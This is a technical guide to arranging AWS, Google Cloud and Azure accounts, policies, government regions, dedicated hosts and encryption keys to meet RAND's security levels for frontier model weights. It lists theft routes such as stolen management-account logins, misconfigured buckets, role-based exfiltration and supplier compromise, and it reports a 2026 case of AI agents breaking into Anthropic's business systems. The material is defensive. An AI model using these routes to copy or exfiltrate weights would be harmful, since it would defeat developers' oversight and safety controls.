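# Matching Cloud Account Designs to RAND's Security Levels for AI Model Weights

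## RAND's five security levels and the parts of a cloud organization

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. For the largest models, they fill terabytes of storage. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's monitoring, usage limits or safety filters. Many developers train and run their models on machines rented from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The security of the weights then depends partly on how the developer arranges its cloud accounts and partly on how the provider secures the systems beneath them.

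*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US nonprofit research organization RAND, defines five security levels for systems that hold the weights of frontier models, meaning models at least as capable as the best of their time. Several AI companies had already published policies promising stronger security for more dangerous models, but these included no concrete security plans. RAND wanted developers and governments to share an understanding of which protective measures stop which attackers. The levels cover both rented and owned machines, so a lab on a commercial cloud has to work out for itself which level it can reach by arranging accounts, encryption keys and permissions.

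### Why the weights are the asset

A model's weights contain the results of its training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting data and research. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of these costs. To use them, the thief needs computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. By 2024, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked and could not be recovered; RAND cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

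Weights are also easier to defend than the other ingredients. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. Weights can take up terabytes, which are harder to move unnoticed, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research know-how, describes a stolen weight file as an "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training technique is useful only to a group with the computing power and talent to apply it.

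The 2024 levels cover only theft, copying and mimicry of weights. They do not cover sabotage or the misuse of a model through its ordinary public interface. They also do not apply to models whose developers have released the weights, since guarding one copy of a public file serves no purpose.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. It did this with the help of 32 experts it interviewed (31 according to the RAND report's concluding chapter). Fourteen were senior staff of frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government national-security personnel, six were prominent figures in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two specialized in insider threats.

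| Attacker class | People, time and starting position | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, several days, no infrastructure or access beforehand | Up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional, several weeks, with personal hacking infrastructure but no access | Up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely thwart most such efforts, where the attack is untargeted or of moderate effort |
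| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, major infrastructure but no access; or an insider with far fewer resources and significant access | Up to $1 million | SL3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people skilled in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, one year, with vast infrastructure and state help such as legal cover | Up to $10 million | SL4 can likely thwart most of these operations |
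| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, with access and infrastructure that a state has built over decades | Up to $1 billion | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of these operations |

The classes are defined by the resources they describe, and their names are only illustrations. OC1 includes hobbyists, but also experts who launch completely untargeted attacks. OC3 includes well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND grouped insiders with outside gangs because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. OC4 covers many of the world's intelligence agencies, and the most capable states can run more than 100 operations of this size a year. OC5 covers the handful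 of operations that such a state prioritizes most.

Attacker budgets rise tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. Although the budget increase from OC3 to OC4 is one of the smaller ones, OC4 introduces an attacker who can intercept communications and act under a government's protection. RAND also claims more for some security levels than for others. It says SL1 and SL3 "can likely thwart" their attackers, while SL2 and SL4 can likely thwart only "most" of their attackers' operations. For SL5, it says only that such a claim could plausibly be made.

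### From attack methods to protective measures

Next came a list of 38 attack vectors, that is, ways of getting closer to the weights. RAND admitted a vector if there was evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that were never made public. The vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
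- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- unauthorized physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. A score of 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20 percent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 percent. These are some of RAND's scores for vectors that matter to a lab on a cloud:

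| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Incorrect configuration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding individual zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Services and equipment the organization uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
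| Side-channel attacks (reading secrets from a machine's physical emissions, for example) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each of these numbers describes a single operation against an average technology company with SL1-type protection, so it does not forecast the result of an attack on a well-defended lab. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, though he may still be several steps from having them. The score for a class of attackers reflects the member best at that attack. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so the published figure is what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average.

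Repeated attempts also raise the odds of success. If ten operations each had an independent 20 percent chance, the top of the band for a score of 1, at least one would succeed about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). RAND notes this effect but treats a score of 1 as out of reach when building the levels.

RAND first assigns a measure against a given attack vector to the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 on that vector. Side-channel attacks, for example, score 1 up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so protection against them begins at SL4. By the table's scores, nine vectors are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for a state, although the text of RAND's report gives the number as eight. They include planted job candidates, armed break-ins and attacks on the physical security of hardware, and a lab whose threat model goes no further than criminals could overlook all of them. RAND then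 adjusted the lists over several rounds with the experts to allow for measures that support each other and for the need for a second defense when one fails. The resulting benchmark for each level lists the measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for a system at that level.

### Rules for reading a level

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has all the controls of SL1 and SL2. RAND generally advises a lab to bring one level to maturity before it invests in the next. But a lab that needs a high level within a few years should start early on whatever takes longest to build.

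Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A lab may patch its software within hours and still lose its weights to a bribed employee, because the attacker chooses the route. A lab's overall grade is therefore its lowest grade in any category, not an average. RAND applies the same reasoning to copies of the weights, since an attacker can steal a less secure copy however well the lab protects the first. A lab that claims SL3 for its main storage but keeps a backup at SL1 is protected against theft only at SL1.

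RAND did not write the benchmarks as a compliance standard. A lab may reach the same protection by other means, so an assessor who finds one measure missing should ask whether another provides equivalent protection. The benchmarks can help identify a system that repeatedly falls short. They do not specify which models need which level, a decision RAND left to others.

RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign power that wants to steal in secret, but it warns that labs will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets within their own borders.

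In newer work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the same five levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from a parallel scale for research insights.

### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3, with some wanting it a little stricter or looser and some wanting to add or drop a few measures. They disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was already sufficient against every attacker, including states, which would make most of the spending on SL4 and SL5 unnecessary. Others held that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation, in which case spending on SL5 would add very little protection against the attacker it is meant for.

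The most controversial measures were those that would slow research down. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Experts also disagreed more about physical attacks, supply chains and human intelligence than about ordinary hacking, which suggests that they disagree partly because their professional experience differs. The follow-up study offers some support for this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about research insights and again found agreement on the two lowest levels. But some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was worth its cost, while most from the intelligence community thought it essential against states.

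A lab that misses SL2 lacks measures that nearly every expert wanted. The SL4 list is what a divided panel thought necessary on balance, so meeting all of it is weaker evidence that a lab would withstand an intelligence agency than it would be if the experts had agreed.

### Accounts, organizations and the people who control them

A cloud provider rents out computing power, storage and software services from its own data centers, and customers keep what they rent in accounts. An account here is a container for resources such as servers and files, not a person's login, and many people and programs may work inside it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls this container an "account", Google Cloud calls it a "project", and Microsoft's Azure calls it a "subscription". AWS describes accounts as the "foundational security boundary" of its cloud and recommends giving data stores their own account, which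 helps limit how many people can reach them.

Resources in one account are what AWS calls "logically isolated" from those in every other account, even when both accounts belong to the same customer. "Logically" means that software separates the accounts, and servers from two accounts can run on the same physical machine.

People and programs act inside an account through identities. In AWS, an identity can be a user, which has long-term credentials, or a role, which has short-term ones. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily, so anyone who steals its credentials has only a limited time to use them. According to AWS's *SRA building blocks*, a guide to security design, new identities can do nothing until someone grants them permission.

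A customer with many accounts joins them into an organization, a tree with a root at the top, groups of accounts below it and single accounts at the ends. Policies that administrators attach high in the tree apply to everything below. AWS offers two kinds that matter for model weights. A service control policy limits what the identities in an account may do. A resource control policy limits what anyone may do to the resources in an account, and can, for instance, block every identity from outside the organization. Neither kind grants access. If an administrator of a research account gives a colleague's role permission to use a storage service that a service control policy forbids for the whole account, the colleague still cannot use it, because both the role's permissions and the service control policy must allow the request.

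In AWS, the management account is the account the customer used to create the organization, and the customer cannot later make another account the management account. Its administrators can create accounts, remove them from the organization, and attach or detach policies. Service control policies do not restrict the management account's own users and roles, so AWS advises customers to keep their resources in other accounts and use the management account only for tasks that require it. An attacker who gains control of it can remove the policies that restrict every other account.

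Other providers concentrate power in the same way under different names. According to Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy*, projects sit below an organization, optionally grouped in folders, and organization administrators can view and manage every project in the company. Above them is the "super admin" of the company's Google Workspace or Cloud Identity account, which manages staff logins. By default, the super admin can assign roles in the cloud, so the person who runs the company's email can also have power over the model weights. In Azure, the top of the hierarchy is a root management group, according to the review site Cloudwards.

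### The control plane and the key service

All these accounts depend on the provider's own software. Its control plane authenticates customers' requests and creates, configures and connects their resources. In an example from AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, when a customer launches a virtual server, the control plane finds a physical machine with room, allocates network connections, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds the firewall rules. The data plane then does the everyday work, such as running the server or fetching a file. Reading a weight file is a data-plane operation, while changing who may read it goes through the control plane. AWS describes control planes as more complicated than data planes. All customers share the control planes, so a flaw in one could affect many customers at once, however carefully each has laid out its accounts.

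The provider's shared services also include a key management service. Labs encrypt stored weights, and the service holds the key and uses it on request without releasing it. Reading the weights then requires permission for both the file and the key, which the lab can keep in different accounts under different administrators.

### A lab in six accounts

A simple layout for an AI lab has six working accounts below the management account:

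```
Organization
 |
 +-- Management account      creates accounts, sets policies; holds no weights
 |
 +-- Corporate account       email, documents, payroll
 +-- Research account        experiments, mostly on smaller models
 +-- Training account        large clusters that produce the weights
 +-- Weight-storage account  encrypted weight files
 +-- Key account             the keys that decrypt them
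 +-- Inference account       servers that run the model for customers
```

When a new server starts in the inference account, it takes on a role and receives short-term credentials. It uses these to request the weight file from the weight-storage account. The provider's software checks the role's permissions, the rules on the file and the organization's policies. If all three allow the request, the storage service calls the key service, which checks the rules on the key in the key account before decrypting. The weights then go to the server and stay in its memory in readable form for as long as the model runs.

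The layout limits the damage from many ordinary security incidents. A thief with a payroll clerk's password gets into the corporate account, which holds no weights and, if permissions are set correctly, can't fetch any. But three of the six accounts hold weights at some point: first training, where they are created, then storage, then inference. Under RAND's rule on copies, all three must meet the lab's target level, and so must the research account from the day someone copies a full-size model into it for an experiment. RAND lists research, training, internal use and public service among the environments that need protection, along with any outside organization that runs the model on its own premises.

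### What the provider runs and what the customer runs

The lab controls only the upper part of this structure. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* assigns the provider the physical buildings, the hardware, the host operating system and the virtualization layer, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. The customer manages the guest operating system inside its virtual machine, the applications and the firewall settings. This division varies by service. A customer who rents a ready-made storage service has no operating system to patch, but still decides who may read the files.

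Splitting security responsibilities with a cloud provider helps a lab at SL1, the lowest level. RAND counts cloud providers' data centers as the physical protection that SL1 calls for, and notes that organizations gain a variety of safeguards simply by using modern platforms. At higher levels, the split limits what the lab can secure. The lab can set any policy for its weight-storage account, but it cannot patch the host operating system beneath its inference servers or decide which of the provider's technicians may enter the building.

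## Choosing how far to separate the weights: account, organization, government region or dedicated machine

To isolate its weights on a cloud, a lab can give them their own account, move that account into a separate organization, rent from a government region instead of the ordinary public service, and put the weights on machines that no other customer uses. The first two steps separate the weights mainly from the rest of the lab, while the last two separate them from the provider's other customers. How many of these steps a lab needs depends on its target security level.

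### Where the weights may sit at each level

At SL1, RAND assumes that the weights sit mostly on rented servers at standard cloud providers. It trusts employees to keep sensitive information on the lab's own devices, networks and cloud servers. An engineer who keeps an encrypted copy of the weights on a work laptop does not break any SL1 rule.

SL2 rules out the laptop. The weights may sit only on servers with built-in access control and encryption, and nobody may turn them into an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system. RAND allows copies that the lab has not registered centrally, such as one a researcher made on a second server, but every copy must meet the SL2 rules. The lab must either block copies that would break those rules or regularly search its network for such copies. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes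 still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expects the practice to shrink. A lab that does this cannot reach SL2, however it arranges its cloud accounts.

At SL3 the weights must sit in a small number of centrally managed locations. There may be one copy each for training, research and production, but staff cannot simply make another. RAND then adds two requirements that an ordinary cloud account does not meet:

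- **The network clause.** If a lab stores weights with a cloud provider, the cloud network must be "dedicated to sensitive data (e.g., AWS GovCloud, not standard AWS)".
- **The device clause.** Devices that store weights, or information critical to their security such as encryption keys, may not share a machine with less secure uses. In particular, they may not share one with other organizations, which is common at cloud providers.

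### A dedicated account

An extra account is free to open, and the lab can still use any chip and location the provider sells. The provider's permission software enforces the boundary between accounts. A role in the research account can read a file in the weight-storage account only if someone has granted permission both to the role and on the storage container (a "bucket" in AWS).

A simple mistake can open that boundary. For example, an engineer who wants to share test data with an outside contractor might edit the permissions of the wrong bucket and let the contractor's account read the weights.

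Resource control policies, which AWS (2024) introduced in November 2024, deal with this kind of mistake, because they apply whatever permissions the bucket itself carries. A minimal version for storage looks like this:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEqualsIfExists": { "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-examplelab" },
    "BoolIfExists": { "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false" }
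  }
}
```

The rule denies anyone outside the lab's organization every storage action on every bucket below it. The last condition exempts AWS's own services, which would otherwise fail at routine jobs such as delivering logs. With this rule in place, the engineer's mistake gives the contractor no access.

The lab needs a service control policy to stop theft in the other direction, in which a thief who controls a role in the training account writes the weights to his own bucket. The lab's resource control policies don't apply to that bucket because it is outside the organization. A service control policy on the training account can deny the account's identities any write to a bucket that another organization owns.

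Several things still get through:

- **Ordinary network traffic.** Both kinds of policy govern requests to AWS services. A program that has already loaded the weights into memory can send them to an outside address without making any such request, so the lab also needs network rules.
- **Services without support.** At launch, resource control policies covered five services, including file storage, keys and stored passwords. In June 2025 AWS (2025) added two more, one of which stores packaged software. Neither batch included the network disks and fast shared file systems from which large training clusters often read saved copies of a model. Where support is missing, AWS tells customers to write a policy for each resource and use monitoring tools to enforce it.
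- **Keys that AWS manages.** These policies can keep outsiders away from encryption keys that the customer manages, but AWS excludes the keys it creates and manages on a customer's behalf. A lab should therefore encrypt weights only with keys of its own.
- **AWS's own roles.** According to the security vendor Native, resource control policies do not restrict calls from "service-linked roles", which AWS services use to act inside a customer's account.

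The largest gap is the management account. Service control policies do not restrict its users and roles, and AWS says that resource control policies do not protect its resources, so weights kept there would have neither safeguard. Both kinds of policy do apply to a "delegated administrator", an ordinary account that the lab appoints to run a service, such as security monitoring, for the whole organization. A lab can move most daily administration into such accounts and rarely log in to the management account.

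Even an unused management account can do more than detach policies from the other accounts. When an organization creates a new account, AWS by default adds a role that gives the management account full administrator rights there. An intruder in the management account can use this role to enter the weight-storage account unless the lab has deleted or restricted the role.

An administrator of the weight-storage account could try to remove it from the organization, which would free it from the organization's policies. The lab can forbid this with a service control policy. AWS automatically applies such a policy for customers of a new, simplified version of its service. A rule named "BlockOrgEscape" blocks closing the account or accepting invitations to join organizations.

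Most of the cost of this step is the labor of writing and testing rules. AWS strongly advises against attaching a service control policy to the organization's root without thorough testing, since a mistake can lock people out of important services across the company. It suggests moving accounts under a new policy one at a time or in small groups. The rules also accumulate. NDX:Try's *Service Control Policies* (2026), the documentation of one AWS organization, lists 19 policies. Apart from AWS's default policy, they come from four separate management systems, and an assessor would have to read them together to know what any one account can do.

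Once that work is done, a dedicated account can meet the SL3 requirement to keep weights in a few central locations without help from the provider. The lab can let only one tightly controlled deployment role create storage or disk snapshots in the accounts that hold weights, and can block researchers from reading the whole file.

### A separate organization

In the second step, the lab moves the accounts that hold weights into a separate organization with its own management account. An intruder who takes over the company's main management account then cannot remove the policies that protect the weights.

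None of RAND's benchmarks requires a second organization, but adding one helps with another SL3 requirement, two independent security layers, each of which must hold even if all the others have failed. An account boundary and the policies above it are not two such layers, because one stolen management login defeats both. Two organizations come closer if the lab also separates the people and the logins. If both organizations use the same company login service, or the same few engineers administer both from the same laptops, an intruder who controls that service or those laptops can enter both. Even with separate staff, both organizations depend on the provider's control plane, and a flaw there could defeat both.

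The lab also has to decide which accounts to move. If it moves only the weight-storage account, training and inference servers must access the weights from the old organization, and each needs an exception to the rule that blocks outside access. It is simpler to move training, storage, keys and inference together and leave email, payroll and small experiments behind. Researchers outside the new organization can then use the large models through an interface without having access to the weight file. This arrangement requires a second set of policies, logs and administrators, but it doesn't limit the lab's choice of hardware.

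Google Cloud and Azure offer the same steps with different tools:

| Step | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated account | Account under service control and resource control policies | Project under organization policies, inside a VPC Service Controls perimeter | Subscription under Azure Policy and role assignments |
| Separate organization | Second organization with its own management account | Second organization with its own super admin | Second Microsoft Entra tenant (a separate staff directory) |
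| Government region | GovCloud | Assured Workloads | Azure Government |
| Dedicated machine | Dedicated Instances or Dedicated Hosts | Sole-tenant nodes | Azure Dedicated Host |

A VPC Service Controls perimeter restricts data moving in or out of a group of projects through Google's services, so it covers much of what AWS's two kinds of policy do. The providers differ most at the government step. Azure Government, like GovCloud, is a separate cloud. Assured Workloads uses Google's ordinary infrastructure and adds controls on data location and staff access, which makes it a weaker match for a network "dedicated to sensitive data".

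### The Cathedral intrusion

A recent break-in at an AI lab is relevant to the value of separating weights from corporate systems. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had used AI agents to enter Anthropic's internal systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) relays the account of the Washington Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report. The agents came in through flaws in other companies' business software and took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

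Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached source code, model weights or Claude users' conversations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统*, adds that some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models. According to the article, Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged part of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that it cut off access the same day.

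How attackers get in matters more to a designer than how fast they do it. RAND lists chat, video-conference and workspace software among the services through which attackers reach a company. At SL3, a lab must check that any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material has security to match its own. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网's account, he called the findings significant and said that connected outside software is a risk for companies generally, but thought that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. A lab is unlikely to make every sales tool as secure as its weight storage, and it does not have to if those tools have no path to the accounts that hold weights.

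The outcome is consistent with such a design, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic has one. Neither news report describes how Anthropic arranges its cloud accounts, and the claim that the weights stayed out of reach comes from Anthropic itself. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Anthropic disputes how fully Cathedral disclosed its activity and accuses it of breaking the rules of the bug-bounty program it was working under. Either way, there is no public record of an attempt to get from the business systems to the weights, so the boundary between them may never have been tested. The criminal syndicate RAND describes has several months, and it would study the stolen messages to learn who administers the training clusters.

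### A government region

AWS GovCloud is a separate partition of AWS with two regions in the United States and its own accounts, permission system and service addresses. An access key stolen from a standard AWS account does not work there. One AWS organization cannot govern accounts in both partitions, so a lab that uses both needs a separate organization for each.

AWS staffs GovCloud with US citizens working on US soil and opens accounts only to US organizations that pass its screening. The US government has authorized GovCloud at FedRAMP High, the strictest standard in its program for approving cloud services that handle unclassified data. RAND first asks for controls of that strength at SL4. At SL3, it asks for the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for contractors who hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The authorization covers only AWS's share of the work,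 so a storage bucket that a lab leaves open in GovCloud is still exposed.

GovCloud is still a shared cloud. Government agencies, defense contractors, universities and private companies all rent servers there, and by default two customers' virtual servers can run on the same machine. A government region therefore satisfies the network clause but does not by itself satisfy the device clause. Other links to the outside remain. Each GovCloud account is tied to an ordinary AWS account for billing. AWS runs much the same software in both partitions, so a flaw in one may well exist in the other. The lab's engineers also use the same laptops and software build tools wherever the servers are.

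New AWS features tend to reach GovCloud late. Resource control policies, one of AWS's main tools for keeping outsiders away from a customer's storage, became available in ordinary regions on November 13, 2024. They reached GovCloud 170 days later, on May 2, 2025 (AWS, 2025). Until then, a lab that had moved to GovCloud for better isolation could not use them there.

Chip supply is a harder constraint. New types of AI server usually reach GovCloud after the main US regions, and even a type listed for GovCloud may not be available by the thousand. The list changes often, so a lab should agree the exact chip, region and quantity with AWS before designing around GovCloud. Frontier models can run there, since AWS has offered some of Anthropic's Claude models to GovCloud customers since 2024. Training a frontier model there, or serving the general public, needs far more hardware. Amazon announced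 in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, with construction to begin in 2026. The plan was for nearly 1.3 gigawatts across GovCloud and the Secret and Top Secret regions, and a single frontier developer could use a large part of that.

### Machines that no other customer uses

When customers share a machine, an unknown flaw in the virtualization software could let another customer read the weights from memory. A large provider's virtualization software is much harder to attack than the average company's software, but renting the whole machine keeps other customers off it.

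AWS sells dedicated machines in two forms. A Dedicated Instance runs on hardware that AWS reserves for one customer's account, but other virtual servers from the same account may share it. A Dedicated Host is a specific physical server rented entirely to one customer. The difference matters under the device clause because RAND also objects to sharing a machine with the lab's own less secure work. Dedicated Instances can satisfy the clause in an account that handles only weights, but may not in an account that mixes production models with casual experiments.

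A lab running large models often gets the whole machine anyway. AWS's full-size Nvidia H100 server has eight GPUs, all assigned to one customer. AWS also sells a smaller type with a single H100, which can leave room on the machine for another customer. To satisfy the device clause, a lab should rent only full-size types and have the provider confirm that no other customer can run on the hardware at the same time. For some newer systems, which join dozens of GPUs across a rack, the lab should also ask whether another customer could hold part of the rack and share its switches.

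Storage is harder to separate because cloud file storage and most network disks spread many customers' data over a common pool of disks. A lab may run its model on whole GPU servers and still keep the master copy of the weights on devices it shares with thousands of other customers. It can avoid this by keeping the weights on the local disks of machines it rents whole, but then it has to build its own system for backups and failed disks. Encryption keys raise the same problem, since the standard key management service also runs on shared devices.

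Ordinary encryption of the shared disks can't count as equivalent to the device clause at SL3, because RAND's benchmarks already require strong encryption of stored weights at SL2 and add the clause on top of it. A lab could still reasonably argue that encrypted data is useless without the key. That argument is stronger if the lab keeps the key on its own device, out of reach of anyone who breaks into the storage service.

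The extra expense depends on how the lab buys computing power, because a whole host costs the same even when it is half empty. A developer that reserves thousands of full-size GPU servers for months at a time pays little or nothing extra, but a small lab that rents a few GPUs by the hour will pay noticeably more. AWS offers Dedicated Hosts only for some types of server. On a dedicated host, the provider still runs the software beneath the virtual server, and its technicians still service the machine.

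### Whether standard AWS can count as SL3

RAND names standard AWS as its example of what falls short of the network clause, so an assessor who reads the clause strictly would fail any design built on it, no matter how many accounts and organizations the design contained.

A functional reading starts from RAND's own rule that a lab may reach the same protection by other means. To use that rule, the lab must know what a government region protects against, and RAND gives no reason next to the clause. Its general comments on SL3 offer some guidance. The main theme of the level is to reduce the number of places an attacker can probe, on the assumption that he may already have unknown flaws or inside access. Judged by that aim, a government region has four advantages over the ordinary service, and a lab can replace some of them:

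| What a government region adds | Can a lab on standard AWS replace it? |
|---|---|
| Fewer and better-screened neighbors | Yes, on servers it rents whole; only partly for shared storage |
| Logins that do not work in the ordinary cloud | Largely, with a separate organization and a separate login service |
| Provider staff limited to US citizens on US soil | No |
| A control plane apart from the one that ordinary customers use | No |

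The two advantages that a lab cannot replace matter most against states, which can recruit a provider's employees or spend years looking for flaws in its systems. SL3 focuses on criminal syndicates and the lab's own insiders. A syndicate is more likely to steal a login, exploit a sales tool or bribe an engineer, and apart from its separate logins, a government region does little to prevent these attacks. A disgruntled employee who has permission to read the weights would also have that permission in GovCloud. A lab on standard AWS can therefore make a defensible case that it offers protection equivalent to SL3 if it has a separate organization, separate logins and whole machines. It should present this as a claim of equivalence and list the two missing protections. A lab that offers only careful permissions and encryption cannot make that case, because the lower levels already require both.

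The device clause leaves less room for interpretation. RAND states it without an "e.g." and singles out the sharing that is normal in clouds. Any lab with large servers can also buy what it asks for, so an assessor has little reason to accept a substitute on the machines that run the model. The two clauses are independent of each other, and common designs often meet one and miss the other:

| Design | Network clause, read strictly | Device clause |
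|---|---|---|
| Dedicated account on standard AWS, ordinary servers | Fails | Fails |
| Separate organization on standard AWS, whole GPU servers, shared file storage | Fails, though the lab can argue equivalence | Met by the servers, missed by the storage |
| GovCloud, ordinary servers | Met | Fails |
| GovCloud, whole servers with the weights on their own disks | Met | Met for the weights; the keys need a dedicated device too |

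Even the last design counts only if it covers every copy of the weights, including those on the servers that answer customers. If a lab keeps its master copy in GovCloud but serves the public from ordinary regions in Virginia, Ireland and Tokyo, thieves can target the copies in those regions, so the lab's grade is that of standard AWS. To reach SL3 on the strict reading, it would have to serve all its users from the government region, with whatever chips it can get there and longer delays for anyone far from the United States. A company with hundreds of millions of users abroad is unlikely to do that, so its claim to SL3 will rest on the argument for equivalence, which it has to make for each region where the model runs.

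## Separating the encryption keys from the weights

A lab that stores its weights on shared disks depends on encryption to keep them secret. Encryption lets the lab guard a 256-bit key, which is only 32 bytes long, instead of terabytes of weights. Anyone who can use the key can still read the weights, so the lab has to decide where to keep the key and who may use it.

Since January 2023, AWS has automatically encrypted every new file in S3, its main storage service, with keys that S3 manages. This default protects against someone who steals a disk. It does little against a stolen login, because S3 decrypts the file for anyone who has permission to read it, without requiring separate permission for the key. A lab begins to separate the keys from the weights when it creates its own key in a different account from the files.

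### One read of an encrypted checkpoint

When the lab has its own key, S3 uses envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the file and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key, which AWS calls a KMS key (for Key Management Service), stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that does its encryption internally. The HSM therefore processes only the small data key, not terabytes of weights.

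A training job regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights as they stand at that moment. For each file, S3 requests a new data key, and KMS returns it in two forms, one readable and one encrypted under the master key. S3 encrypts the file with the readable form and then erases it from memory. It stores the encrypted form next to the file. When an inference server later loads the checkpoint, these steps follow:

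1. The server uses its role's credentials to sign a request for the file and sends it to S3 over an encrypted connection.
2. S3 checks the role's storage permissions and the bucket's rules, then sends the encrypted data key to KMS.
3. KMS checks whether the role may use the master key. If so, an HSM decrypts the data key, and KMS returns it to S3.
4. S3 decrypts the file, sends the weights to the server over the encrypted connection and erases the readable data key.
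5. AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records the use of the master key.

S3 handles both the data key and the weights in readable form during this process. A lab can avoid that with client-side encryption, in which its own servers encrypt the weights before uploading them and decrypt them after downloading. S3 then handles only ciphertext, but the lab has to write and maintain the loading software.

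### Two policies in two accounts

If the master key is in a separate account, step 3 checks both the key policy, which is attached to the key in the key account, and a policy attached to the server's role in the inference account. According to AWS's *Allowing users in other accounts to use a KMS key*, the key policy determines who can have access, and the role's policy determines who does. The request fails if either policy lacks the permission or if a service control policy forbids it.

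The key policy can name a whole account or a single role. In a worked example from AWS, the key policy opens the key to all of a second account, whose administrators then decide which roles may use it. That is too loose for model weights, because anyone who takes over the administration of the inference account could grant the key to a new role. A tighter statement names the one role that loads the model:

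```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::222222222222:role/ModelLoader" },
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringLike": {
      "kms:EncryptionContext:aws:s3:arn": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-weights/model-7/*"
    }
  }
}
```

The condition uses the "encryption context", a label that S3 attaches when it encrypts a file and must supply again to decrypt it. By default the label is the file's full address. With this statement, the role can decrypt one model's files but not another model's files under the same master key.

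Anyone who manages permissions in the key account can still grant themselves use of the keys, because AWS's *Default key policy* gives the account that owns a key full access to it. The lab should keep that account's staff small and separate from the storage team. Besides the main key policy, an assessor has to check "grants", which are permissions attached to a key separately, and the second key policy that AWS creates when a customer shares a key through its resource-sharing service. An explicit denial in the main key policy overrides anything the second policy allows.

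### The log entry

The CloudTrail entry for a decryption shows which role used which key, and its encryption context shows which file the role read. If the key and the role are in different accounts, AWS logs the entry in both, so the key account still has a record if an intruder tampers with logging in the inference account.

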